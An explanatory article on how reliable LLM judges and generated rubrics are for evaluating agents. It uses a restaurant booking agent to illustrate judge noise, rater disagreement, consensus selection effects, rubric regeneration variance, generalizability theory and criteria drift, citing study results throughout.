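A single score from each person doesn't show whether they would score the same run differently next week. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) divides the uncertainty about a new rating into raters' own inconsistency, lasting differences between raters, and uncertainty about the group's average. More ratings reduce only the last of these. To separate inconsistency from lasting differences, some people have to rate the same run twice.

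### Finding the cause

The team can start with a grid that has a row for each run, a column for each criterion, and the range of scores in each cell. If "communicates clearly" has a wide range on most runs, its wording is probably the problem. If one run has a wide range on most criteria, the run itself is probably hard to judge. If only one cell has a wide range, such as the party of 12 under "enforcing the rules", the team can read the raters' reasons for their scores.

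| Likely cause | Test | Sign that this is the cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge noise | Repeat the same judge on the same run, changing nothing | Its scores move | Average several gradings, or define the score levels better |
| Missing evidence | Give every rater the full record and the relevant rule | The spread falls | Change what raters see |
| Vague criterion | Rewrite it, then ask new raters to score the same runs | The spread falls on many runs | Keep the new wording |
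| Hard run | Ask someone with more knowledge or time | That person can settle it with reasons | Send such runs to a person |
| Different standards | Compare groups that have the same evidence and wording | Each group agrees internally, but they still differ | Report the disagreement |

The easiest test is to run the judge again on the same input. Suppose the judge that gave the party of 12 a 4 does so five times in a row, so noise is an unlikely cause. The team then shows the judge the party size from the tool call next to the limit of eight. The score drops to 1, so the cause was overlooked evidence.

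Running one judge repeatedly can't reveal everything a second judge would. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges were 86% consistent with themselves at a setting that allows random variation, while different judges agreed on 76% of items. Prompt wording and answer order also affected verdicts. When noise causes the spread in ratings, *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes regrading the items whose scores vary most more often than the others, to reduce the largest errors within a fixed budget.

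Asking the judge how sure it is doesn't replace these tests. Lail had a model predict the rolls of 500 three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the descriptions held no information, and 15 when they were so informative that its predictions were almost perfect.

Disagreements that come from raters holding different standards need the most care, because rewording the criterion can hide them. In Narayanan's reanalysis, the experts and the crowdworkers were each consistent as a group, but the two groups hardly agreed with each other. Suppose a restaurant can't seat a party on the date requested. Staff want the agent to offer only another date, while guests would like it to suggest a restaurant nearby. A rewritten criterion can force every rater to give the same score, but whoever rewrites it then sets the restaurant's policy. The owner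 should make that choice, and the report should show both groups' scores until the owner decides.

### Making a judge more consistent

In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to minimise the spread of ratings. GPA stands for goal, plan and action, and their method uses a separate model judge for each aspect of an agent's work. They had Claude Sonnet 4 grade 59 runs of a research agent five times each, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated the standard deviation of each run's five scores.

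The judge of plan quality was the noisiest, with an average standard deviation of 0.171 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.628 when its five gradings were treated as five raters. The researchers then ran OpenEvolve, a program that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt and keeps the versions that do best on a chosen measure, in this case a low standard deviation. The evolved prompts often had finer score levels and more explicit rules. For plan quality, the standard deviation fell to 0.078 and alpha rose to 0.814. On runs of a coding agent, the same method raised the tool-calling judge's alpha from 0.539 to 0.743.

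A steadier judge makes it easier to notice real changes in an agent, but the target included no human ratings. An instruction to give every run 0.5 would bring the standard deviation to zero. Checking alpha would catch this, since it can't be calculated when every score is the same. But a judge could also follow an instruction to give longer plans higher scores very consistently, and checking alpha would not catch that. Jia and colleagues report no comparison between scores from the evolved prompts and human scores, so the plan-quality judge's accuracy may have improved, worsened or stayed the same.

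Other experiments show that consistent ratings can still be inaccurate. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges graded legal reasoning about human rights cases. Their alpha was 0.41, while the human raters' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.09 to 0.14. Even so, the judges' scores did not match the average human score well, and the paper concludes that the judges shared a rating pattern of their own.

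*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges on small edits to texts. The judges scored 0.945 for stability when an edit changed only the style, but 0.319 for responding when it changed the content they were meant to assess. A judge can also be consistent because it has a bias. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer it reads will repeat its verdict as long as the order stays the same. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 models and 541,000 judgements, found that judges with very repeatable verdicts often had a severe bias towards answers in a particular position.

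Agreement between different judges has the same weakness. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge made 92 errors on criteria for medical answers. Three other judges repeated those errors in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent. A low spread on such a criterion could have been mistaken for a sign that the ratings were correct.

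### Why disputed items can flatter a judge

He and colleagues examined the opposite problem, in which human disagreement makes a judge look good. They call their method Consensus-Sensitive Judge Evaluation. It sorts items by how closely people agree, then compares the judge with people separately in each group. They applied it to published human ratings of three software tasks:

| Task | Items | People per item | High consensus | Partial | Low |
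|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of code | 1,163 | 3 | All match | Two match | All differ |
| Commit messages, which describe a change to code | 400 | 6 | Range of 0 | Range of 1 | Range of 2 or more |
| Readability of code | 124 | 9 | At least 5 match the median | 3 or 4 match | Fewer than 3 match |

They used the range for commit messages because the median of six scores is often not a whole number. Consensus was low on 45–50% of the commit messages, 7% of the readability items and, depending on the criterion and programming language, 3–12% of the summaries. These shares differ partly because low consensus was defined differently, and the scores of six people can easily have a range of 2. Even so, people fell short of high consensus on more than a third of items for every criterion.

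A common way to assess a judge is to compare how closely it agrees with the pooled human label and how closely people agree with each other. GPT-4 scored how well commit messages explained the reason for a change. On the 200 most disputed messages, its scores had an alpha of 0.63 with the human median, while the people's alpha with each other was 0.40, so GPT-4 appeared to be a much better rater than the people.

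This comparison is unfair because a median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to match than one person's score. He and colleagues therefore held out each person in turn and compared that person's scores with the median of the other five. Pooling these comparisons gave an alpha of 0.57, which reduced GPT-4's lead from 0.24 to 0.06, no longer statistically significant. When they compared GPT-4 with one person at a time, without pooling, it kept a small but significant lead of 0.07.

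Even with a fair baseline, the choice of runs can make a model judge seem better than people. Suppose two people mark runs pass or fail, and a researcher keeps only the runs on which they disagree. Their agreement with each other on these runs is 0%. A model judge that also marks pass or fail will agree with exactly one of them on each run, so its average agreement with them is 50%. Random marking would get the same score.

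The same thing happens less obviously on a 1 to 5 scale. Some runs enter the disputed group only because a person made a mistake, while the judge's mistakes don't affect which runs enter. The group therefore contains a disproportionate share of the people's mistakes but not of the judge's.

He and colleagues used two controls for this effect:

- **Split panel:** Three of the six people decide which commit messages count as disputed, and the other three supply the ratings for the comparison. Averaged over all 20 ways to choose the first three, GPT-4's lead on the disputed messages was only 0.03.
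- **A person in the judge's place:** The researchers treat one person as the judge and let the others decide which items are disputed. This person is no better than the rest of the panel on average, so a consistent lead must come from the selection.

GPT-4-turbo had seemed to beat people by 0.43, for both Java and Python, at judging whether disputed code summaries covered the right content. In the control, a person took the judge's place and led the two remaining people by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo led the same two people on the same summaries by only 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

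Selecting items by consensus can also overstate how well people agree. Human raters agree perfectly on unanimous items by definition, partly because nobody happened to make a mistake. When He and colleagues held out one rater and used the other five to select the high-consensus commit messages, the held-out rater's alpha fell from 1 to 0.93 on one criterion and 0.76 on the other. GPT-4 was still significantly worse than people on both.

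Across all items and on every criterion, the best judge from each original study agreed with the human median less closely than a held-out person did. The gap was only 0.03 for explaining the reason for a change and was not significant for readability. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine several judges did not consistently do better. The panels had three to nine people and rated code and text about code, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to agent runs, but the selection effect will, because it comes from how the researcher picks the items.

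For comparisons that need one number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement. For item $i$, let $C_i$ be the average distance between two people's scores, $D_i$ the average distance between the judge and a person, and $R_i$ the average distance between a random scorer and a person. Then

$$\text{HCA}=\frac{\sum_i w_i(R_i-D_i)}{\sum_i w_i(R_i-C_i)},\qquad w_i=\max(0,\,R_i-C_i).$$

A judge no better than the random scorer gets 0, and one as close to people as they are to each other gets 1. Their worked example has three items on a scale where all five scores are equally common:

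| People's scores | $C_i$ | $R_i$ | Weight | Judge's score | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | – |

The result is $(2\times1+0.67\times1)/(2\times2+0.67\times0.67)$, or 0.60. The item with scores of 1, 3 and 5 has no effect because the raters' scores differed from each other more than random scores would differ from them. This keeps disputed items from dominating the result, but a judge could do very badly on them and still get a high score. He and colleagues recommend reporting the groups separately alongside this number and keeping human review for contested items.

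### Does it pay to send disputed runs to people?

That advice assumes that disputed items are a good use of reviewers' time. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested this with translations from Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Three models scored 3,000 translations from 0 to 100, of which 207 contained major errors. A reviewer with time for 300 translations would find very different numbers of these errors depending on how they chose:

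| Choice of 300 translations | Major errors found |
|---|---|
| At random | about 21 (10%) |
| Widest range between the three scores | 95 (46%) |
| Lowest mean score | 169 (82%) |

Choosing translations by the spread of their ratings worked far better than choosing at random, but choosing by the mean rating worked far better still. A terrible translation that all three judges rate 30 out of 100 has no spread. Wide disagreement without a low score was an especially weak sign of an error.

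The same three models supplied both the scores and the labels in this test, although they could see a human translation when labelling. That overlap may have favoured the mean, so Metzger labelled 500 translations by hand. The mean still did better, ranking a translation with a major error above one without such an error 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the range. Both samples contained extra high-risk translations, so the percentages would differ in ordinary work.

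Kohli found a similar pattern with a panel of nine judges. The majority was wrong 37% of the time when at least one judge dissented, compared with 9% when the judges were unanimous. But the judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 questions. Checking all 681 would find 90% of the errors, compared with 68% for a random selection of the same size, a modest gain for so much reading. The other 29 errors were unanimous, so a review based on disagreement would miss them.

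Spread can also be no better than chance for choosing which items should get more human labels. Lail used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people, and tried to predict how people's answers would divide. A tenth of the pairs then received more human labels. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain predictions removed 8.2 units of error, about the same as the 8.3 removed by choosing at random. Many of those pairs were uncertain because people read them differently, and more labels can't change that. Choosing pairs by an estimate of how much the model had left to learn about them removed 15.0 units, but choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far removed 14.3. The ranking that Lail had planned in advance to test had no clear advantage over ranking by uncertainty.

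The variation between one judge's repeated scores is also a weak guide to which verdicts are wrong. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) found that scores varied more for a wrong verdict than for a right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using this variation to decide which responses to pass to a larger model worked no better, for the money, than averaging repeated scores and adding a one-sentence criterion to the prompt.

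A judge's confidence can work better if its probabilities are informative. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a cheap judge sent the 31% of comparisons it was least confident about to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two harder sets of tasks, the cheap judge had to send 74%. The method was less reliable where elaborate writing made the cheap judge confident in wrong answers. The second opinion also came from a model, so the result is only weak evidence of what human review would add.

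None of these experiments involved sending agent runs to people for review. The restaurant's safest plan is to send reviewers mainly the runs with the lowest scores, then some with the widest spread of ratings, plus a random share to catch errors that every judge makes. Out of 100 reviews a week, that might mean 60, 20 and 20, though no experiment supports this exact split. A failure rate estimated from all 100 must be weighted in the same way as one from any enriched sample.

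## Whether another sample or judge would give the same rubric

The spread of ratings measures how much graders disagree when they all use the same rubric. The restaurant may also want to know how much the rubric itself depends on chance. If the team had drawn a different 60 runs, or asked the model for a second draft, it might have ended up with different criteria and given its agent a different score.

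Four things could change, and a test should change only one of them at a time:

| What changes | What stays fixed | Evidence for agent rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of runs | The way of deriving criteria, the judge | No published test seems to exist |
| The generation run | The inputs, the generator and its prompt, the judge | Scores compared for coding and safety agents |
| The wording | The meaning of the criteria, the judge | Mostly from student essays and other short texts |
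| The judge | The rubric and the runs | A few tests, mostly with similar judges |

In each case, the team can compare the criteria, the scores those criteria give to the same runs, or the resulting ranking of agents. One of these may be stable while another is not.

### Generating the rubric again

The most direct measurements come from software tasks. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026), an agent explored a project and wrote about ten weighted yes/no criteria for each task. A judge then scored proposed code changes by the weighted share of criteria they met. For each of 100 tasks, the researchers generated three rubrics from identical inputs.

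The three sets looked very similar. They averaged 10.4 to 10.5 criteria per task and divided the weight among four broad areas in almost the same way. But the same code change received scores that differed by about 0.11 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Generating a new rubric moved scores four times as much as repeating the judge did:

| | Same rubric, judged again | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
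| Standard deviation of a change's score | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Agreement on the order of four changes (Kendall's τ) | 0.96 | 0.73–0.75 |

A team that tests only the judge's consistency will therefore think its scores are much more stable than they are.

Averages over many tasks were steadier. With the three sets of rubrics, a change that passed the project's tests outscored one that failed them 84%, 84% and 82% of the time. Each task had its own rubric, so quirks in individual rubrics could partly cancel out. The restaurant uses one rubric for every run, so it doesn't get this benefit. If its draft leaves out the limit on party size, the omission affects every oversized booking.

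*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training agents to act safely, includes a similar test. GPT-5.1 wrote five rubrics for each of 200 instructions, and the researchers scored the agent's runs with all of them. The average score on harmless tasks ranged from 0.47 to 0.57, depending on which set of rubrics was used. Two rubrics for the same instruction gave scores that differed by 0.12 on average. By comparison, rubrics from two other companies' models gave scores that differed by 0.13 and 0.14 from those of a human-revised rubric. The paper calls GPT-5.1's rubrics reasonably consistent, but a 0.05 improvement in the agent's score would be hard to distinguish from the effect of using a new set of rubrics.

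Relying on one rubric per case can also mislead a team choosing a rubric generator. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a stress test of generated rubrics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 96% and 98% with one rubric per test case, but 81.5% and 82.2% when averaged over three rubrics per case. For Claude Opus 4.8, the verdict varied from rubric to rubric in 27 of 45 cases.

### Rewording the rubric, and locking it

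A judge may read "confirms the booking details" differently from "repeats the date, time and party size to the guest", even if the team means the same by both. RULERS, a method that Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, developed for grading texts, tries to limit this freedom in three steps:

1. A model converts a human rubric into a detailed specification with 20 checklist items, descriptions of the score boundaries, and rules for evidence. Code stores it with a hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. The judge uses this locked version for every text.
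2. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present (0, 1 or 2) and supplies quotations from numbered sentences. Code checks that the quotations are really there.
3. A regression fitted to 200 human-scored texts turns the marks into a score. A final adjustment makes the distribution of scores match the human one.

Hong and colleagues tested the method on argumentative student essays, summaries, essays by learners of English, and short texts written from structured data, but not on agent runs. Across four judge models, RULERS agreed with human scores better than four other methods in 14 of 16 combinations. Both exceptions were Llama models grading summaries. These are the quadratic weighted kappas with GPT-4o-mini as the judge:

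| | Student essays | Summaries | Learners' essays | Texts from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gives a score directly | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| The same, then calibrated | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| RULERS | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| RULERS without locking | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| RULERS without evidence | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| RULERS without matching the distribution | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

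The second row is the fairer baseline, because the other methods in the main comparison had no human scores to learn from. RULERS still has a large lead on both kinds of essay, but its lead on summaries is within the margin of error. Removing any step lowered agreement on all four datasets, though the drops from removing locking were each less than 1.5 standard errors.

The researchers also reversed the order of the rubric and paraphrased it. Agreement with human scores changed little for RULERS and more for methods that gave the judge the raw rubric. Scores from two wordings can agree equally well with human scores on average and still differ on many individual texts, so this is limited evidence of stability.

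Locking the specification prevents later changes but doesn't show that a second attempt would produce the same one. Hong and colleagues repeated the first step three times and got the same traits and 20 items each time, but their prompt template fixes the number of items and supplies the list of traits. The kinds of evidence required varied more. For summaries, the number of items requiring a sentence-level quotation had a standard deviation of 7, out of 20 items. They did not report scores from the three versions.

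For agents, there is some evidence on format, which barely mattered for Asgari and colleagues' hand-written criteria.

### Giving the rubric to another judge

Siro and colleagues used GER-Eval, their framework for studying criteria written by models, to test whether one model's criteria work for others. Five models applied criteria from GPT-4o and from Llama 3.3 to the same texts. The table shows how well the five agreed, measured by the intraclass correlation for each criterion:

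| Criteria written by | Dialogue responses | Biomedical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.73 to 0.81 | −0.02 to 0.19 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 to 0.78 | 0.00 to 0.19 |

The paper describes agreement on dialogue as about 0.7 to 0.8 for both sets of criteria, but only two of GPT-4o's seven criteria reached 0.7. Agreement on "Relevance", which appeared in both sets, was 0.73 for Llama's version and 0.54 for GPT-4o's, so judges can apply one version of a criterion more consistently than another with the same name.

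The near-zero agreement on biomedical summaries may be due more to the task than to the transfer. When the same models judged those summaries using human-written criteria, their scores correlated with people's at 0.30 at most. A restaurant may likewise find that judges agree on clear messages but not on a complicated deposit policy.

Changing the judge had smaller effects in tests on agents, though the judges were less varied. Asgari and colleagues saw little difference between three Claude models. *RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluates personal health agents with simple yes/no criteria, was more consistent than a more general rubric by a similar margin with each of four Gemini models. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of agents that edit PowerPoint slides, is a better test because it replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with another company's model, GPT-4.1. It reports minimal deviation in the visual checks.

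The same model can give different scores depending on its settings. When Gerek and colleagues raised their judge's reasoning effort from none to medium, the average score shifted by more than 0.10 for 107 of 400 code changes. The team should therefore record a judge's settings as well as its name.

Some of a judge's noise can come from how the criteria are written. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 graded 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 written by Qwen3-32B, five times each. Its verdict varied on 2 of the Claude criteria and 9 of the Qwen criteria.

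### Deriving the rubric from another sample

No one seems to have tested whether a second sample of agent runs would give the same rubric, but the detection formula gives a rough idea. A fault that occurs in 10% of runs will almost certainly appear in both of two random samples of 60. A fault that occurs in 2% of runs has a 42% chance of appearing in only one of them. Criteria for common faults should therefore recur, while criteria for rare faults will often depend on which runs are sampled.

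A small sample can also affect which candidate rubric wins. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, the six candidates for τ-bench matched 17, 19, 19, 18, 20 and 18 of the 26 selection results. The winner was ahead by one run, so a different rubric could easily have won on another 26 runs. The experiment used one split of the data, one random seed and one judge.

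The restaurant could measure the effect with a resampling test:

1. Set aside a held-out set of tasks that several versions of the agent have all attempted.
2. Draw several separate samples of 60 runs from the rest of the log. Overlapping samples would make the rubrics look more alike than they should.
3. Derive two rubrics from each sample, using the same method and settings every time.
4. Match criteria across rubrics by meaning, without showing the matcher which sample each came from.
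5. Score the held-out runs with every rubric, using the same judge and pass rule.

The second rubric from each sample separates the effect of the sample from that of the generator. Let $D_{\text{same}}$ be the average squared difference between the pass rates from two rubrics based on the same sample, and $D_{\text{diff}}$ the same for rubrics based on different samples. Then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{generator}}=\frac{D_{\text{same}}}{2},\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{sample}}=\frac{D_{\text{diff}}-D_{\text{same}}}{2}.$$

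If $D_{\text{same}}$ is 32 and $D_{\text{diff}}$ is 50, in squared percentage points, the generator contributes a standard deviation of 4 points and the sample contributes a standard deviation of 3. If people have to comment on the runs, four samples of 60 runs take about 20 hours at five minutes per run. They need to comment on each run only once, because both rubrics from a sample can use the same comments.

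The matching step needs a baseline, since even unrelated rubrics may both mention clarity. *RubricRM* (2026), a method for grading images, generated five rubrics per instruction and matched their criteria by meaning. For image generation, similarity was 0.76 between rubrics for the same instruction and 0.60 between rubrics for different instructions of the same type, so the 0.76 should be judged against 0.60 rather than zero.

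### Two rubrics with half their criteria in common

Suppose the test produces three rubrics, each with four equally weighted criteria. All three include the first two criteria in the table, and each has two of its own. The table shows the percentage of held-out runs in which each of three versions of the reservation agent met each criterion.

| Criterion | Rubric | Version A | Version B | Version C |
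|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces the rules | All | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Gathers the details | All | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Uses tools correctly | 1 | 95 | 85 | 70 |
| Confirms the booking | 1 | 85 | 75 | 80 |
| Offers an alternative when it declines | 2 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Answers questions correctly | 2 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Asks no needless questions | 3 | 40 | 70 | 95 |
| Keeps messages short | 3 | 40 | 70 | 95 |
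| **Score with rubric 1** | | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| **Score with rubric 2** | | 85 | 75 | 60 |
| **Score with rubric 3** | | 65 | 75 | 80 |

Rubrics 1 and 2 share half their criteria and rank the versions the same way, but their scores differ by 5 to 10 points. With a pass mark of 80, version B would pass under one and fail under the other. Rubrics 1 and 3 also share half their criteria, but they rank the versions in opposite orders. Version A is careful and asks many questions, which helps it follow the rules but lowers its score on the criteria that rubric 3 adds.

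The percentage of matching criteria therefore can't replace the scoring step. If the rankings differ, the restaurant has to decide how much it values short conversations, which more sampling can't settle.

### Whether to add runs, judges or rubrics

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational measurement, divides the variation in scores among its sources. It is the method that Song and colleagues used to compare human and model scores on essays. If several raters grade the same runs on the same criteria, the sources are:

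| Source | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Run | Some runs are better than others |
| Rater | Some raters are more lenient on everything |
| Criterion | Some criteria are easier to meet |
| Run × rater | Raters put the runs in different orders |
| Run × criterion | A run is good in one respect and poor in another |
| Rater × criterion | A rater is especially strict on one criterion |
| Remainder | Combinations of all three, and random noise |

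The team first chooses what to measure. Variation between runs is the signal if it wants to tell good runs from bad ones. If it wants to compare versions of the agent, the signal is variation between versions, and the tasks become a source of error. The team also has to choose between relative and absolute error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to model judges, explains that relative error includes only what changes the order of the responses, while absolute error also includes what shifts all scores up or down. The restaurant needs relative error to rank versions and absolute error to apply a fixed pass mark.

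For a ranking of versions on $n_t$ tasks by $n_j$ judges, the error variance and the reliability are

$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{vt}}{n_t}+\frac{\sigma^2_{vj}}{n_j}+\frac{\sigma^2_{vtj}}{n_tn_j},\qquad G=\frac{\sigma^2_v}{\sigma^2_v+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_v$ is the real variation between versions. The term $\sigma^2_{vt}$ is large if different versions do well on different tasks, $\sigma^2_{vj}$ is large if different judges favour different versions, and the last term includes noise. Suppose a pilot study estimates these four variances as 0.10, 0.60, 0.04 and 0.80. The restaurant can afford 300 gradings per version:

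| Tasks | Judges | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.82 |
| 60 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.79 |

With one judge, even unlimited tasks can't raise the reliability above $0.10/(0.10+0.04)$, or 0.71, because adding tasks doesn't shrink the judge term. For a fixed number of gradings, the best ratio of judges to tasks is $\sigma^2_{vj}/\sigma^2_{vt}$, here 1 to 15. Three judges give almost the best reliability and take less work to set up than five.

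Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated these quantities from 350,000 judgements of chatbot responses. On questions from MT-Bench, a set of chat tasks, the maximum reliability with one judge was 0.60 for judges drawn from a mixed group of nine models, including a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 for judges drawn from a group of six current models. Reaching 0.8 with 30 questions would take 25 judges from the first group or five from the second. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the team says which judges it would accept.

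Changing the scoring method helped more than adding a few judges. When Anand replaced a general 0 to 5 rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, a 1 to 10 scale and some reference answers, the number of judges needed fell from 18 to 3 on matched data. Anand made these changes together, so the result doesn't show which mattered most. At first, 99.8% of the repeated gradings were exact copies because the service was returning stored responses, which would make a judge appear to have no noise if a team overlooked it.

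*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies the theory to essay grading by models from several providers. None of these studies covers agent runs, but a team can use the same formula for them and treat the rubric as another source of variation. This adds a term $\sigma^2_{v\rho}/n_\rho$, where $n_\rho$ is the number of rubrics and $\sigma^2_{v\rho}$ measures how much the differences between versions depend on the rubric. If the team uses only one rubric, adding tasks or judges cannot reduce this term.

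Measurements by Gerek and colleagues show roughly how much extra rubrics can help. With one rubric and one grading, a code change's score has a standard deviation of about 0.083. Grading the change five times with that rubric lowers this only to 0.081, while grading it once with each of three rubrics lowers it to about 0.048. Generating a rubric cost them about 25 cents and each grading cost half a cent, and a rubric can be reused for every attempt at the same task. The restaurant could likewise score its held-out runs with three independently derived rubrics before it freezes one. If the new version of its agent beats the old one under only one of them, the restaurant should find out which criteria are responsible before releasing the new version.

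## How criteria change as people grade and models revise

A rubric can also change while the sample and the judge stay the same. People who grade runs notice faults they hadn't thought of and change their minds about existing criteria. Models rewrite rubrics when asked to improve them. Revisions by people or models can make a rubric better or worse.

### EvalGen and criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied how people change their criteria while using EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. It works in four steps:

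1. GPT-4 reads the prompt that the developer wants to test and suggests yes/no criteria. The developer edits, deletes or adds criteria, and chooses whether code or a model should check each one.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion.
3. While the candidates run, the developer gives a thumbs up or down to a sample of the outputs.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches these grades, and it shows the developer how closely the whole set matches.

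Developers can also grade at least five outputs before they see any criteria.

EvalGen measures the match in two ways. Coverage $C$ is the share of bad outputs that at least one check fails, which is the same as "flawed caught". The false failure rate $F$ is the share of good outputs that at least one check fails, or one minus "correct passed". The tool combines them into

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{2\,C\,(1-F)}{C+(1-F)}.$$

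A set of checks that fails everything has perfect coverage but an alignment of 0. The developer can also set a limit on $F$.

EvalGen chooses outputs for grading by alternating between those that look worst and those that look best, based on the checks they fail. In a test on two tasks with 16 grades each, this gave better alignment than choosing outputs at random.

The resulting checks missed bad outputs and rejected good ones. In a task of writing product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, compared with 49% for nine checks from an earlier, fully automatic tool. Both sets wrongly rejected 39% of the good outputs. On medical records, both tools caught only a third of the bad outputs. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria themselves for this test, so it doesn't show how well other users would do.

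Nine developers who had built products with language models then used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. They had to write checks for the work of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, with instructions not to extract hashtags.

Five of the nine developers changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted new criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted their existing ones. Two developers at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

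Developers also interpreted the rule about hashtags differently. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one developer wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. Both got the same check, a program that searched for the hash sign, but it matched only the grades of the developer who wanted Nike listed.

People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading, a problem Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. Tuning a judge on those grades would have fitted it to a standard the participant no longer held.

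### What nine participants can show

If 30% of developers behave in a certain way, a random group of nine has a 96% chance of including at least one who does. A small study can therefore find common behaviour but not measure how common it is. Five out of nine is 56%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 86%. The participants had also answered a Twitter post about validating automatic checks, so they may have thought about their criteria more than most developers would.

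The paper makes a stronger claim, that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people judge outputs. It argues that more time wouldn't have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs, much as courts refine the law when new cases arrive. That seems plausible, but 40 minutes is too short to test it. The study also didn't measure whether the new criteria were better than the old ones.

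No one seems to have repeated the study with a larger group, but users of later tools have behaved similarly. In *iRULER* (2026), participants discovered flaws in their own rubrics by applying them to samples of writing. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a participant who had a criterion for blood loss and added one for age after noticing that blood loss is more severe in children. Participants in that study seldom deleted criteria at this stage. If people mostly add criteria, the list can become hard to manage, and *ValiAssist* (2026), on feedback for programming students, warns that accumulated criteria may overlap or conflict. All three are studies of new tools, so they provide little evidence about how a rubric changes over months of use.

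### Learning, inconsistency and lowered standards

A waiter who grades the same run differently a month later may have learned something, may be inconsistent, or may have got used to the agent's faults.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people learn as they label. Each of 25 people labelled 30 dialogues for techniques of social influence, such as flattery, then about 175 other dialogues, and then the original 30 again. On average, only 65% of the first-round labels for a technique were applied again in the second round.

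Some of the changes look like learning. People often replaced the vague label "liking" with a more specific one, and the experts agreed with each other slightly more the second time (an alpha of 0.41, up from 0.38). A model also predicted the labels on the other dialogues slightly better when its 30 example dialogues had the later labels instead of the earlier ones (0.536, up from 0.521). Part of this gain may come from a question-and-answer session that the researchers held after the first round, which could have made the later labels more like those on the other dialogues. The annotators also felt more competent, though this is weak evidence that they had improved.

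In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers scored the same research idea twice, usually a few weeks apart. Their scores were only moderately consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59. The average rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, within the margin of error, and the weights they gave eight criteria didn't change significantly. Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence of inconsistency than of drift in one direction. The researchers had to use a fixed list of criteria, so the study couldn't show whether they would want to add new ones, as EvalGen's users did.

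The study also tested whether fitting a model to people's scores led to lasting gains. The researchers fitted the model to the first round's scores and used its highest-rated AI-generated ideas in the second round. These scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the unchanged idea rose by 0.44, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain disappeared. Their interval for the corrected gain runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is still possible. Their advice to include an unchanged item in every round is sound, because without one they would not have known that scores might be rising anyway.

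The direction of the changes helps separate inconsistency from a new standard. An inconsistent person should move about as many runs from pass to fail as from fail to pass. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, gave two annotators 80 hidden repeats each. One kept 61 labels, changed three others to "annoying" and changed four from "annoying" to something else, which looks like inconsistency.

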